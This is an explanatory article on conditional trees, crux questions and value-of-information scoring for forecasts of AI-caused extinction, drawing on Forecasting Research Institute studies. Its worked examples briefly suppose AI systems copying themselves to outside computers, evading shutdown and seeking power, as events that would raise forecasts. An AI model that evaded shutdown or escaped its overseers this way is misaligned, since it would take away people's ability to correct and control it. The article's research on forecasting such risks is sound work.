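# Conditional trees and crux questions: finding the premise on which a low forecast of AI catastrophe depends

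## What does it mean for a low forecast to rest on one premise?

Conditional trees and crux questions are techniques for finding which beliefs a forecast depends on. Both involve asking forecasters what their forecast would become if some other event happened first. Researchers have mainly applied them to the disputed question of whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or a collapse nearly as bad, this century. People who have thought hard about that question give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and a percentage alone doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

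The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found a large disagreement about AI risk between AI experts and superforecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the probability of threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Bridget Williams, in work published with the institute, counts 80 of them as experts on relevant subjects and 89 as superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI catastrophe more broadly, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

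The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organizers paid people for persuading others. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned a few months earlier that numbers alone persuade hardly anyone, because people want to know what the numbers mean. But the participants also had explanations, and four months to discuss them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely the further off any embarrassing result would be. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones.

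Another possible explanation, compatible with that one, is that the participants spent their time on the wrong arguments. If a superforecaster's 0.38% forecast depends on a single belief, months of good argument about anything else will barely change it.

### Splitting a forecast in two

U stands for the ultimate question, the distant outcome in dispute, which here is human extinction caused by AI by 2100. C stands for some other event that might happen first. The conditional probability P(U|C), read "the probability of U given C", is the probability a person gives to U assuming that C happens. It does not measure how likely C is. For example, someone can think a large asteroid strike next year is extremely unlikely and still be nearly sure that harvests would fail after one.

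Either C happens or it doesn't, so any forecast of U is an average of two conditional forecasts, each weighted by its chance of applying:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Suppose snow is 10% likely tomorrow, and a train has a 60% chance of running late in snow and a 5% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a late train is 6% plus 4.5%, or 10.5%. People who estimate a probability directly often haven't done this sum. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines an expert who first gives an outcome U a 10% chance. The expert then considers one related event, estimates the pieces separately, and gets a total of 13%. Molly treats the mismatch as useful because it means that thinking about the event changed the expert's mind.

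A question is a crux for someone if its answer would change their forecast of U. Some cruxes matter far more than others because of how premises block the routes to catastrophe.

A defeater is a premise that, if true, blocks a route to catastrophe. "Every laboratory will screen its DNA orders" might block a route that depends on a mail-order pathogen, but would leave the others open. A common-mode defeater is a single premise that blocks every route. The term comes from engineering, where a common-mode failure is one fault, such as a flooded basement, that disables the main pump and all its backups.

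*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) considers a two-premise argument for catastrophe: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It describes four ways one of these premises could fail. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that stop them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Someone certain of any one of these could give a low forecast without studying how AI might use pathogens or drones.

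Few people with low forecasts are certain that AI won't cause a catastrophe. A premise is load-bearing when the forecast would be many times higher if the premise were false, and most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that it is false.

### Two forecasters at 0.13%

Take a forecaster, A, who sees five routes by which AI might cause extinction: an engineered pathogen, a war that AI systems provoke, and three more. A also believes that people will always notice a dangerous system and shut it down in time. That belief is A's common-mode defeater. If it is false, A gives each route a 20% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. All five routes then fail with probability 0.8⁵, about 33%, which leaves 67% for extinction. But A gives the belief only a 0.2% chance of being false, and if it is true there is no extinction. With C standing for "the defeater fails":

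P(U) = 0.002 × 0.67 + 0.998 × 0 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Forecaster B, who has no such conviction, accepts the same five routes but applies the 67% only if five conditions are all met. AI systems far more capable than people must arrive before 2100. They must acquire harmful goals, developers must deploy them anyway, the systems must hide what they are doing, and governments must respond too late. B treats these conditions as independent and gives each a 28.6% chance. The probability that all five are met is 0.286⁵, or about 0.19%. Multiplying that by 67% again gives about 0.13%.

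Now let the world surprise each of them once. A's defeater fails, and A goes from 0.13% to 67%, a 500-fold rise. One of B's conditions comes true, and B goes from 0.13% to about 0.45%, a rise by a factor of 3.5. B reaches A's new position only after four more surprises:

| B's conditions that have come true | B's forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13% |
| One | 0.45% |
| Two | 1.6% |
| Three | 5.5% |
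| Four | 19% |
| Five | 67% |

Arguments about the routes themselves change either forecast very little. Suppose an expert proves that the pathogen route would certainly work once the obstacles were gone. A's forecast rises from 0.13% to 0.2%, and B's to 0.19%. That is the most this argument could raise them, because both forecasters had already granted most of the expert's claim.

How much a forecast depends on one premise is a matter of degree. Strictly speaking, B has common-mode defeaters too, because every route closes if any one of the five conditions stays false. But B's five defeaters are weak, each about 71% likely to be true, while A's single defeater is 99.8% likely to be true. A forecaster between these cases might have two independent defeaters, each with a 4.5% chance of failing. That forecast would also be about 0.13%, and would rise to about 3% without one of the defeaters.

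The definition has two parts because either can hold without the other. In B's case, catastrophe requires every condition, so all of the remaining risk depends on each one, but learning that any one condition is met would not raise the forecast very far. A discovery can also raise a forecast a lot while accounting for almost none of its risk. If a forecaster at 0.13% would move to 50% after a discovery they give a one-in-a-million chance, the discovery would multiply the forecast nearly 400 times, yet it accounts for less than 0.05% of the risk in that forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues call questions "red flags" if a positive answer would change minds a lot, even if that answer is very unlikely.

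### How sure can A be?

A's arithmetic depends on that 0.2%, and there are reasons to distrust that figure. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same identity to reassuring scientific estimates, with the safety of particle colliders as its test case. It considers a hypothetical report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That number is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

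Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is this close to zero, doubt about the reasoning behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because practically any other value is higher. That seems right, and it applies fully to A.

To gauge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top journals do. They treat retraction rates as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. A's 0.2% chance that the defeater fails is near the bottom of that range. That seems too confident for a belief about what people and machines will do over most of a century, unless A has unusually strong support for it. If the defeater has a 2% chance of failing, A's forecast should be 1.3%, and at 10% it should be 6.7%.

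A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, because catastrophe then requires both to be wrong. The forecaster with two independent defeaters can reach 0.13% without being more than about 95% sure of anything.

B can also be wrong, but in a different way. If each of its conditions were 50% likely instead of 28.6%, the forecast would rise to 2.1%, about sixteen times as high. This would take five errors in the same direction, though none of them would have to be large.

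### Why the stated reasons may not help

No one can tell from a forecast of 0.13% alone whether it rests on one premise or several. Asking for the forecaster's reasons helps less than one would hope. Forecaster A, whose forecast rests on one premise, might list five considerations to be thorough, even though four of them don't affect the forecast. Forecaster B, whose forecast depends on several conditions, might mention only the most vivid one and so seem to rely on a single premise too.

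Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Only 6.1% of the conclusions drew on more than one chain of premises, and for 76% the supporting argument left at least one premise unstated. People in conversation probably give their favorite argument and stop, so these figures don't establish that nearly every guest's opinion depends on a single chain. Koçak and colleagues also caution that the reasoning people express may not match the private reasoning that led them to an opinion.

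People can also seem to disagree about more things than they do. The same study compares Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks the problem of controlling superintelligence can't be solved in the long run. Four of their disagreements would disappear if they agreed on whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

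Molly describes someone whose answers to several questions all depend on a single idea, such as how competent institutions are, though another person would treat those questions separately. Two of B's conditions might be linked this way, since reckless developers and slow governments could both result from weak institutions. If so, one condition coming true would make the other more likely, and B would move further than 0.45%. B would then be somewhat closer to A than B's list suggests.

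Written catalogs of objections tend to favor positions that rest on one premise over those that rest on several. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* collects positions that are each supposed to refute the whole worry about AI and extinction on their own, and it acknowledges that this approach may miss positions with several complex dependencies.

A more direct method is to name a premise and ask what the forecast would be if it failed. Asked this about their own premises, A answers 67% and B answers 0.45%.

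Those answers determine what evidence each of them should watch. A can reasonably ignore most AI news. A new model that designs better proteins makes one route to catastrophe easier but barely changes A's forecast. But a well-documented case of a system evading every attempt to shut it down bears on the one belief A's forecast depends on, even if the case isn't conclusive. If it raised the chance that the defeater fails from 0.2% to 5%, A's forecast should rise to 3.4%.

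B has to follow several kinds of news at once and should expect to revise the forecast in steps. An onlooker who saw one of B's conditions come true and the forecast rise only to 0.45% might think B stubborn, but B would be multiplying the probabilities correctly. The likelihood of the news matters too. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) score a question by how much a forecaster expects its answer to change their forecast, so a huge but extremely unlikely change earns a small score.

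### Moving one person, or explaining a disagreement

The definition of a crux so far applies to one person. A question can also account for a disagreement between two people, which is a much stronger property.

Suppose a third forecaster, D, puts extinction at 20%. D agrees with A on everything, including the 67%, except how likely the defeater is to fail. D gives that a 30% chance and A gives it 0.2%. If they learned that the defeater fails, both would forecast 67%, and if they learned that it holds, both would forecast zero.

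By comparison, take a question about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Say D gives researchers a 40% chance of solving it, and would forecast a 5% chance of catastrophe if they did and 30% if they didn't. The question is then a serious crux for D, but A, who relies on the shutdown belief, hardly moves either way. The gap between their forecasts, now about 20 points, would shrink to 5 if alignment were solved and grow to 30 if it weren't. Weighted by D's probabilities, the average gap is still 20 points, so D would learn a great deal from the answer, but it wouldn't be expected to bring the two forecasts closer.

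If D disagrees with B instead, there may be no single crux question. D could accept B's five conditions and give each one a 79% chance, which also produces a forecast of 20%. When one condition comes true, D's forecast rises to about 26% and B's to 0.45%, so the gap widens. The gap closes at once only if a condition permanently fails, because both forecasts then fall to zero.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an explanatory crux. Two groups might disagree about how soon AI will be able to write code that improves itself, yet agree that this ability would be seriously dangerous. If both groups were asked to suppose that AI already had the ability, they should give similar forecasts of catastrophe. When the researchers looked for such questions, they found that the most informative ones for each side were fairly distinct. People with high forecasts cared most about alignment,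 while people with low forecasts cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The researchers concluded that, in many cases, looking further into one group's uncertainties would not persuade the other.

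## How is a conditional tree built?

A conditional tree is a way of finding the events worth asking a forecaster about. It is useful because usually nobody knows about a belief like forecaster A's shutdown belief, and A may never have put it into words. The tree puts a few events in date order, branches on whether each one happens, and ends every path in a forecast of U.

### A tree with two events

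Suppose a forecaster considers two events. C1 happens if an AI system copies itself to outside computers by 2030 and runs there for a month before anyone stops it. C2 happens if an AI system kills at least 1,000 people by 2040 without anyone intending it. The forecaster gives C1 a 20% chance, and gives C2 a 50% chance if C1 happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 5% if both events happen, 1% if only one does, and 0.1% if neither does.

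Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path. Multiplying that chance by the forecast at the end of the path gives the path's contribution to P(U).

| Path | Chance of the path | P(U) at its end | Contribution to P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | 20% × 50% = 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| C1 only | 20% × 50% = 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| C2 only | 80% × 10% = 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Neither | 80% × 90% = 72% | 0.1% | 0.072% |
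| Total | 100% | | about 0.75% |

Two thirds of the 0.75% comes from the path where both events occur, although that path has only a 10% chance. If C1 happens, the forecast rises to 3%, the average of 5% and 1%, and if C2 then happens too, it rises to 5%.

Separate answers about C1 and C2 would not be enough to build this tree. C2 has an 18% chance overall. Treating the two events as unrelated would give a 3.6% chance of both happening, instead of 10%, and a P(U) of 0.55%. Multiplying the forecast by a separate factor for each event errs in the opposite direction, because it counts the information they share twice. C1 alone multiplies the forecast by about 4.0 and C2 alone by about 4.3, so using both factors gives nearly 13% for the path with both events, instead of the forecaster's 5%.

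### The interview

McCaslin and colleagues built their trees between May 2022 and October 2023. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually, for about an hour each.

The researchers wanted people with a range of views, but they found the experts through their funders and their own contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the probability of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The researchers brought in superforecasters partly to get some low forecasts, but most of the events in the study still came from people with high forecasts. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn what low forecasts depend on.

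An interviewer first explained conditional trees and asked for P(U), without asking for reasons. The interviewee talked a little about what drives the risk, then brainstormed events that could happen by a first date, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise the forecast a lot. The interviewee picked the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and forecast U again, supposing it happened. The interviewer drew the result on a shared screen and moved on to a second date, and to a third if time allowed. The dates were at first 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these worked poorly for people who expected rapid progress, so the interviewers later let people choose their own. If someone's forecast was already very high, the interviewers sometimes asked for events that would lower it.

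The 10% rule limits which events an interview can use and how far they can raise a forecast. P(C) × P(U|C) is one part of P(U), so it can't be larger than P(U), and an event with a 10% chance can multiply a forecast by ten at most. If Forecaster A's forecasts are consistent with each other, no single event that satisfies the rule can raise A's 0.13% above 1.3%. A gives only a 0.2% chance that the shutdown belief is wrong, so that event doesn't qualify.

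A sequence of events can get around this, because an event could also qualify if it is 10% likely given the one before it. If three events have chances of 10%, 10% and 20%, each given the one before, the chance that all three happen is 0.2%. An interviewer might lead A to the failure in steps, first with a system that evades shutdown for a day, then one that evades it for a month, and finally one that nobody can shut down.

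The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the "highest value" questions, though they didn't explain how they would judge value. Several experts said the format made them think in new ways. But interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than milder, more likely ones, and some, mostly older professors, wouldn't keep to the format. The interviewers also regretted not asking how likely each event was.

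### From an expert's words to a question

Few of the events were precise enough to forecast. A team of eight turned the events into questions with dates and criteria, a step called operationalization. For each event, they drafted several versions and compared how much of the expert's idea each one kept, what cases it would wrongly include or miss, whether anyone could check the answer, and how hard the question would be to think about.

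One expert imagined a warning shot in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative matter, for example by blacklisting them. The expert added the conditions that the episode causes significant harm and that the response is inadequate (a "crappy workaround" or "security theater").

The question writers called this an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It resolves positively if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any one of the following:

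- keep at least 1% of the population from a substantial part of their financial assets for a year, or freeze domestic owners' assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
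- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

The writers gave existing figures for comparison. In the United States, for instance, people who can't vote because of a felony conviction make up about 2.5% of the voting-age population, half the threshold for voting.

Anyone can use these criteria, but they contain neither of the expert's two conditions. If a country used AI age checks to keep children off social media, and children made up more than 10% of the population, the question could arguably resolve positively even though nobody had lost control of their destiny. An AI watchlist that barred 2% of residents from flying for years, with a sham appeals process, wouldn't count, although it is very close to what the expert described.

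The condition about the response probably matters more for forecasting extinction, because an alarming incident that leads to serious reform might lower the risk. Keeping such a condition was possible, since another question, about AI killing more than a million people, requires a panel of experts to find that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. But the answer then depends on who sits on the panel, and every added condition makes the event less likely. McCaslin and colleagues report that they sometimes removed conditions to make events more probable, and they may have done so here.

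Using an expert panel also turns a question into one about what the experts will believe. One interviewee's original event was that it is physically possible to create a virus capable of causing extinction and that small groups can get the technology. The finished question is whether, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of biologists will think such a pathogen will be possible within 70 years, and at least 30% will think it could cost under $5 million.

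### The surveys

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each, estimating P(C) and P(U|C). The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's rough value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects its answer to change their forecast of U. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well stood in for them and ranked the questions separately.

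Thirteen questions went into a longer survey. Eleven came from the interviews, including two that the researchers picked at random from the low-ranked ones to check the filter. The other two were popular questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

The filter doesn't seem to have worked very well. One of the two questions picked at random, about AI systems buying goods on their own, came second among the 2030 questions when experts rated them. The question about a million deaths failed the filter, but the researchers added it to a later survey, where superforecasters gave it their highest average score. Only four to eight people rated each question, so either result could be chance. Still, some of the 60 or so questions that nobody examined at length may be good.

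In the longer survey, participants were meant to spend about 20 minutes on each question. The eight superforecasters answered all thirteen, and eleven experts each answered three or six. They gave P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and P(U|not C) follows from the averaging rule. For example, suppose someone puts P(U) at 1%, P(C) at 20% and P(U|C) at 3%. The probability that both C and U happen is then 20% × 3% = 0.6%. The remaining 0.4% of P(U) comes from the 80% of cases where C doesn't happen, so P(U|not C) is 0.4% / 80% = 0.5%.

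Some sets of answers are impossible. If P(U) is 1%, C can't have a 50% chance and lead to a 4% forecast, because 50% of 4% is 2%, which is already more than P(U). When someone entered figures like these, the survey prompted them to try again.

These answers covered one event at a time. To build a tree, the researchers took four of the superforecasters' top questions and listed all sixteen combinations of yes and no. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination, and the probability of U if that combination occurred. The sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%, and each person could see the overall P(U) that their answers implied. This is a lot of work even for four questions, and each extra question doubles the number of combinations, so ten questions would have 1,024. The experts never did this survey, so only the superforecasters have a full tree.

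### Bayesian networks, causes and Delphi panels

A conditional tree is a simple kind of Bayesian network, in which arrows connect uncertain events and each event has a table of its probabilities given the events with arrows pointing to it. If C3 depends on C1 only through C2, the network needs no arrow from C1 to C3, and nobody has to estimate C3 separately for worlds with and without C1. Bayesian networks can have many branches and outcomes, but McCaslin and colleagues used only a short series of yes-or-no events leading to U. They found that people could learn the basics in about ten minutes.

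The links in a tree need not be causal. A falling barometer raises a forecaster's probability of a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require causal links or ask people whether their links were causal.

Some of the conditional forecasts are hard to interpret because the same event can affect them in opposite ways. A warning shot is evidence that AI systems are dangerous, which should raise a forecast, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which should lower it. P(U|C) is the net result of both effects. A reader of the study asked why experts thought extinction more likely after an administrative warning shot. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered that question, and that those experts might expect a weak reaction to this kind of event or think it hard to recover from. In the institute's other study, concerned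 participants, many of whom were the same people as these experts, thought extinction less likely after escalating warning shots that involved many deaths or extensive damage.

A tree can therefore help explain why someone's forecast is low without showing what to do about the risk. Preventing an indicator event might remove a warning sign without reducing the risk itself.

McCaslin and colleagues also compare their method to a Delphi panel, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing feedback from the group. A Delphi panel can improve estimates once someone has chosen the questions. The tree interviews were used to choose the questions, and each interviewee worked alone. A panel can also estimate the probabilities for a tree that someone else has drawn, which combines the two methods.

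### Swapping trees

Researchers have tried to compare people's views by asking them all many conditional questions about one outcome, then checking which events matter most to whom. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* used this approach. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* (2025), about work with Rajashree Agrawal, Molly Hickman objects to giving everyone the same questions. Hickman argues that people who disagree often think in different basic concepts, so a shared list may not fit how either side reasons.

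Under the proposal, each person draws a tree and then forecasts on the other's. They might disagree about which events belong in the tree, how likely those events are, how much they matter, or how they are related. Hickman also thinks people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to produce one from scratch.

Forecaster B's tree has five conditions, each with a 28.6% chance, and a 67% chance of extinction if all five hold, for a total of about 0.13%. Forecaster A might fill in the same tree by giving each of the first four conditions a 90% chance and the last, that governments respond too late, only 0.3%. If A kept the 67%, the total would again be about 0.13%, but readers could now see that A's low forecast depends on confidence that governments will respond in time. Or A might find all five conditions likely and still give extinction a tiny chance, which would suggest that A relies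 on something B's tree leaves out.

McCaslin and colleagues asked people to fix inconsistent answers, whereas Hickman would keep them. Keeping them seems reasonable when the forecaster learned something from considering the event. It is riskier when the probabilities are very small, because an arithmetic mistake could look like an important discovery.

Hickman reports no test of the swap, though the idea is attractive. The trial in the post was a session at a 2023 forecasting conference, where half the room wrote crux questions and the other half judged them by forecasting. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, also wrote questions, and the judges didn't know which ones were the model's. On average, the model's questions scored as more informative, but Hickman stresses that the tournament was very small.

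### Reducing the labor

McCaslin and colleagues call the labor their method requires one of its primary limitations. Even at the intended pace, the eight superforecasters needed a combined 35 hours or so for the thirteen long questions. Giving all 75 questions the same attention would have taken 200 hours. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. The researchers suggest holding shorter interviews that yield one or two questions each, and using crowds or language models for some steps.

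By 2026, language models could do much of the question writing. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. AI agents searched the web, proposed rough questions and added precise criteria. Other agents rejected any questions that looked ambiguous, trivial or impossible to check, leaving 1,499 of 14,073. A person then checked 100 of these, at 13 minutes per question, and found that three had no valid answer and that the automatic system had resolved 96 correctly. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need to be thrown out, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus.

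*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) builds on the same tools to turn research papers into forecasts, at roughly $1 to $20 per question. AI reviewers critique each draft, and other agents split the most important questions into component events and recombine their probabilities. The recombined figure sometimes differed considerably from a direct forecast, often because the formula didn't account for how the components depended on each other. The two-event tree above has the same problem if someone treats C1 and C2 as independent.

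All of Bosse and colleagues' questions had answers within about three months, while many tree questions run to 2050 or 2070. Their checks tested for clarity, so they would not catch the loss of the expert's two conditions from the administrative warning shot, because the criteria that replaced those conditions are clear enough.

Choosing an informative event is harder for the models than writing a clear question. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, together with recent news. For each question, a model had to propose one event that would be settled within a given 30-day window, and it was scored on how far the market price moved when the event was settled. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits (a unit of information). Picking a moment at random would score 0.007 bits, and picking the best moment in hindsight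 would score far more, 0.129. More capable models did better, so those released since would probably score higher.

Small differences in wording had large effects on these scores. One market was on whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of 2025. One model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether police would arrest and charge a suspect. The first question scored 0.135 bits because the arrests moved the market. The second scored only 0.002 because the charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted. Dai and colleagues also compared pairs of very similar questions that both had a numerical threshold, and found that 84% of the pairs used different numbers. The percentages in the administrative warning shot may matter just as much.

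A model may not be able to predict its own cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a small GPT model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times. Before seeing any of the forecasts, the model predicted which factual questions they would differ on. The researchers pooled these predictions with the actual points of disagreement and grouped those with the same meaning. Only 13% of the groups contained both a predicted and an actual disagreement, compared with 39% when the labels were shuffled. Comparing the finished forecasts revealed cruxes that asking the model in advance did not. However, the study counted every crux equally, so the model may have missed mainly unimportant ones.

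This is a little worrying for the tree interview, which also asks people to say in advance what would change their minds. The same test would be hard to run on a person, who can't make nine fresh forecasts without remembering the others.

Language models have begun to conduct interviews too. In *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026), 246 people completed interviews with an AI system that adjusted its questions to their expertise. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes a chatbot that asks practitioners one question at a time and requests examples when an answer is vague. These interviews were about people's knowledge and working practices. Getting someone to name an event and make a consistent forecast conditional on it is a different task, but much of the interviewing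 technique would still apply.

Other projects use language models to simulate the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fills in a risk model using both a human Delphi panel and a panel of simulated experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the two on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts gave lower estimates and differed less from one another than the humans did. They also sometimes estimated that AI would help attackers less with a harder task than with an easier one. Too little variation is a particular problem for crux-finding, because researchers want to study the disagreements.

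Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, argues that AI systems have overtaken the best human forecasters, and reports that some developers' systems have beaten prediction markets by wide margins. Such a system could fill in all 1,024 combinations of a ten-question tree. That might be enough for a government that wants to know which events to watch for. But somebody would still have to ask A why A's forecast is 0.13%, because the system's conditional forecasts wouldn't explain it.

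## How is a crux question scored?

A tree interview can produce dozens of candidate questions, along with a forecaster's P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) for each one. Those three probabilities are enough to rank the questions. In its two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute ranked the questions mainly by value of information (VOI), the expected change in a forecast of U.

That change can't be measured by averaging the percentage-point changes that the two answers would produce, because they cancel out. Rosenberg and colleagues, whose ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, give the example of a forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance at 20%. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. A 35% chance of rising 8 points and a 65% chance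 of falling 4.3 points average to about zero. The same is true for any question and any consistent forecaster, because today's forecast is already the average of the forecasts that the two answers would produce, weighted by how likely each answer is.

One participant in the study, whose forecast was 0.000001%, came across this rule by accident. They said on a call that there was maybe a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized that the forecast might already be too low, and decided to raise it tenfold.

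### Putting a number on a change of mind

The researchers start from the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With base-10 logarithms, which both studies use, Alice's 20% forecast scores log 0.2, or about −0.70, if the catastrophe happens and log 0.8, or about −0.10, if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and each tenfold drop in the probability given to the actual outcome lowers the score by one point.

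Suppose AI does copy itself, and Alice moves to 28%. If the catastrophe then happens, the move will have gained her log(0.28/0.20), or 0.14613. If it doesn't happen, the move will have cost her 0.04576, because she gave the right answer 72% instead of 80%. She now thinks the first outcome is 28% likely and the second 72% likely, so she expects to gain

0.28 × 0.14613 − 0.72 × 0.04576 ≈ 0.00797

This expected gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new forecast and the old one. The general formula is:

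D(if C) = P(U|C) × log [P(U|C) / P(U)] + P(not U|C) × log [P(not U|C) / P(not U)]

The divergence is zero if the forecast stays put and positive if it moves in either direction, so rises and falls no longer cancel. Alice's fall to 15.7% has a divergence of 0.00267. VOI is the average of the two divergences, weighted by the probabilities that Alice gives the two answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(if C) + P(not C) × D(if not C) = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

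An alarming event can have zero VOI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the public data behind the study, includes a skeptic with the alias Eve. Eve gave a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve's forecast of AI catastrophe was 3% and would still be 3% if all this happened, so Eve would learn nothing about U from such attacks, though Eve might care a great deal about them.

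### How much there is to learn

A score of 0.0045 means little on its own, so it is natural to compare it with the score of the best possible question, which is U itself.

The comparison is easier after rewriting the formula. Multiplying out VOI gives four terms, one for each combination of answers to C and U. The first is P(C) × P(U|C) × log [P(U|C) / P(U)]. Since P(C) × P(U|C) is just the probability that both events happen, this term equals

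P(C and U) × log [P(C and U) / (P(C) × P(U))]

The other three terms have the same form. The fraction inside the logarithm compares the probability that the two events occur together with what it would be if they were unrelated. The four terms add up to the mutual information of C and U. It is "mutual" because swapping C and U leaves it unchanged, so Alice expects to learn exactly as much about U from C as about C from U.

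A different grouping of the same terms shows the maximum. Entropy, written H(U), is the penalty a forecaster expects to suffer under the logarithmic score:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U)

Alice's entropy is 0.2173 now. It would be 0.2575 at a forecast of 28% and 0.1887 at 15.7%, so her expected entropy after learning the answer is 0.2128. The difference is the same 0.0045, so VOI is the expected reduction in entropy. Entropy can't go below zero, so no question's VOI can exceed H(U), and a question reaches that limit only if its answer always settles U.

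The percent of maximum, or POM VOI, is VOI divided by H(U). For Alice it is 0.0045 / 0.2173, or 2.08%. She expects the answer about self-copying AI to remove about a fiftieth of her uncertainty. Changing the base of the logarithms changes VOI but not POM VOI.

An answer reduces uncertainty only on average. If AI does copy itself, Alice becomes less certain, because her forecast rises from 20% to 28%, which is closer to even odds. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equate the divergence after a positive answer with the fall in entropy after that answer. For Alice, the divergence is 0.008, but her entropy rises by 0.040. This mistake doesn't affect their scores, because the scores average over both answers.

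In *Information and Inaccuracy*, Roche and Shogenji use this kind of case to argue against treating information as a reduction in uncertainty. They imagine five rival hypotheses, one at 60% and four at 10% each. An experiment that left all five at 20% would maximize uncertainty, yet any sensible journal editor would prefer it to one that changed nothing. They interpret mutual information instead as an expected gain in accuracy, which is how Alice's score was calculated above.

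### Why raw scores hide the skeptics' cruxes

The maximum VOI depends heavily on a person's starting forecast. It is about 0.24 at a forecast of 25%, the median for the concerned participants when Rosenberg and colleagues' project began. At 0.1%, the skeptics' median, it is about 0.0034, lower by a factor of 71. Because a skeptic at 0.1% is already nearly sure whether AI will cause a catastrophe, finding out for certain would have a lower VOI for them than the self-copying question has for Alice, although that question removes only 2% of her uncertainty.

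Ranking questions by raw VOI would therefore make it look as if hardly any matter to skeptics. The concerned group's best near-term question had a median VOI 40 times that of the skeptics' best, but only about twice the POM VOI.

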